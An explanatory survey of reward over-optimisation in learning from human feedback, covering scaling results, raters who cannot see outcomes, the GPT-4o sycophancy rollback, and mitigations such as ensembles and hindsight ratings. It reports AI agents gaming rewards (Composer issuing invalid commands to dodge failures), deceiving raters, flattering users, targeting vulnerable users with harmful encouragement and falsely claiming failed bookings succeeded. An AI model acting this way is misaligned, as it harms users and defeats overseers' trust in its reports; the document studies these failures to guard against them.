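Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher learned reward still means a higher true reward. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of language-model responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

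The true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, the change in true score was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

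Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing this effect in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model

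true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy may not have moved far enough to use everything the comparisons reveal. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

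The test used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. The best true gain closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M itself fitted about as well in some settings. Over that range, the data grows 500-fold but √(log M) rises by only 40%. The proof assumes that engineers choose each pair without knowing anything about its rewards, so it does not cover raters who grade whatever the agent has just learned to do.

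Over-optimisation also occurs in products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters, trained mainly on comparisons by paid annotators. Before launch, people preferred each new version's responses to the previous version's in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model consistently overestimated how often people would prefer responses that had been optimised to score well on it.

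The reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of internal testing prompts. In a week-long trial, engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The engineers now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again with the next three versions. The trials show when the reward model stopped predicting engagement, but not whether more engagement was good for users.

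### When the rater cannot see enough

A reward model can predict people's approval perfectly and still be wrong if people cannot see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand in front of them, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

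Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. The rater sees an observation o, which may fit several trajectories, and judges by the average return of the trajectories they consider possible:

apparent return = Σ B(τ | o) × return(τ), summed over the trajectories τ.

B(τ | o) is the probability the rater gives to trajectory τ after seeing observation o. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, standard reward learning with unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent return instead of the true one.

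Suppose the delivery robot can choose whether to film the parcel. An undamaged delivery is worth 10 and a damaged one −5. Without film, a trusting customer assumes a 90% chance that the parcel is undamaged, so the apparent return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. If the robot damages the parcel, it gets 8.5 without film and −5 with it. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent gets a better evaluation by making the rater overestimate its performance.

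A suspicious customer creates the opposite problem. If they assume only a 40% chance that an unfilmed parcel is undamaged, the apparent return from delivering without filming is 1. The robot then stops to film every parcel, even if the delay reduces the value of a perfect delivery from 10 to 8. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal for the apparent return but not for the true one with a truly best policy that is not optimal for the apparent return. They prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

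If engineers know what the rater sees and believes, they can include it in the rater model. Lang and colleagues tried this on two small software-installation tasks, in which an agent could hide error messages or produce unnecessarily long logs. Standard learning chose the wrong policy in all four tests, while learning with the improved rater model chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the reward. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, engineers can't learn from comparisons which one the rater would prefer. The rater then needs a better view, like the one the white lines provided.

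### When people approve of what is bad for them

People can reward the wrong behaviour even when they see everything an agent does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

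OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

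Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update. User trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could easily have the same bias as the new reward.

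The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

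OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. A Meta experiment isolated the effect of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about one message in a thousand. They added this prediction to the existing rewards, which had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

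| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, which may be what some users wanted. But users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes, although users were showing that they liked the conversation. As a result, the chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user had not tried to leave.

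### When the agent influences the rater

An agent trained on approval can exploit a liking for flattery that users already have, as GPT-4o may have done, but it can also change what people believe or do, and so change their ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied both problems with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, then repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations and trained it on them. The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 different conversation openings.

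| Setting | What earned approval | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking travel | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |

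Harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds of training. In the therapy and politics settings, the agent catered to wishes and opinions the users already had. In the other two, it influenced what users believed or did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic, because a user who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The agent learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice. Even so few users are enough because encouraging them raises the average rating. Suppose every user gives either +1 or −1. An agent that never encourages harm gets an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. One that encourages only the vulnerable 2% gets 1. The gain is tiny, but the agent loses no reward from the other users. An engineer who looks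 only at average ratings would see a small improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The simulated profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made these users easier to identify, but the agent also learned to target them without that description. Williams and colleagues did not test the method on real users, partly for ethical reasons.

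### Fresh grades on new behaviour

New grades correct the reward model's overestimates. If someone walks with the delivery robot through the underpass and grades the trip "bad", the refitted model will no longer score that route highly. The earlier Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues showed why people have to keep grading as the agent's behaviour changes.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a very fast version of this cycle at Cursor, which makes programming tools. Its coding agent, Composer, learns from users' responses, and the company can release an updated version every five hours, so each update uses data from the current version or one very close to it. In a trial with users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The trial does not show how much of the improvement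 came from updating so often.

Composer learned to hack its reward despite fast updates. The engineers discarded examples in which it issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The engineers started counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. They had noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which measures behaviour rather than approval.

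New grades do not correct an agent's behaviour if the person giving them rewards the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round of training, and the agent's behaviour became more harmful as a result. Likewise, someone who watches only the recordings will not see the pedestrians in the underpass, however many grades they give.

### Ensembles and cautious estimates

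An ensemble of reward models can help detect behaviour that the grades do not cover. The agent then maximises a cautious score, such as the models' average score minus their standard deviation. Suppose three models score an unfamiliar trip 8, 3 and 1, and a familiar one 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6. The unfamiliar trip has the higher average, 4 compared with 2, but its standard deviation of 2.9 reduces its cautious score to 1.1. The familiar trip's cautious score is 1.7.

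Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or cautious estimates reduced over-optimisation, including one whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite a theoretical result that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate of it succeeds.

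This protection depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. If the underpass looks empty in every recording, all three models may confidently give it an 8. They would also all predict, correctly, that users like flattery. Caution also leads the agent to avoid unfamiliar behaviour that might be better.

### Grades given after the outcome

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who has just received shopping advice must guess whether the product will suit them, and the agent can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. Hindsight feedback removes this incentive by asking for the rating after the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome during training, so nobody has to make a bad purchase. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the agent cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about the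 product.

In one experiment, researchers trained shopping chatbots with a language model acting as the customer. The customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. Buying a product without that feature had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. The utility of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, as the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose.

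Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who also made simulated purchases.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, which shows how little an immediate rating can reveal.

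Shopping suits hindsight feedback because the outcome is quick to simulate and easy to judge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. Hindsight also helps only if the person giving feedback can see the problem in the outcome. A customer who receives an intact parcel doesn't know that the robot brushed past someone in the underpass.

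### Signals beside approval

When people approve of something that harms them, the reward needs information other than their approval. Han and colleagues used helpfulness and safety rewards for this purpose, and helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight on hearts. But in a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can always make up for a less helpful answer. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

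Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy even after filtering, so they kept the annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. This limits the influence of any one reaction, but a reward based mainly on annotators can also fail, as version 12 showed.

Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the agent's scores on safety tests, so the agent looked safer than it was.

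Using another language model to review each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data often reduced harm, but no version tested worked best in every case. In the booking setting, the reviewer stopped the agent from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. That question is harder to recognise as harmful, especially for a reviewer that does not consider why the agent asked it.
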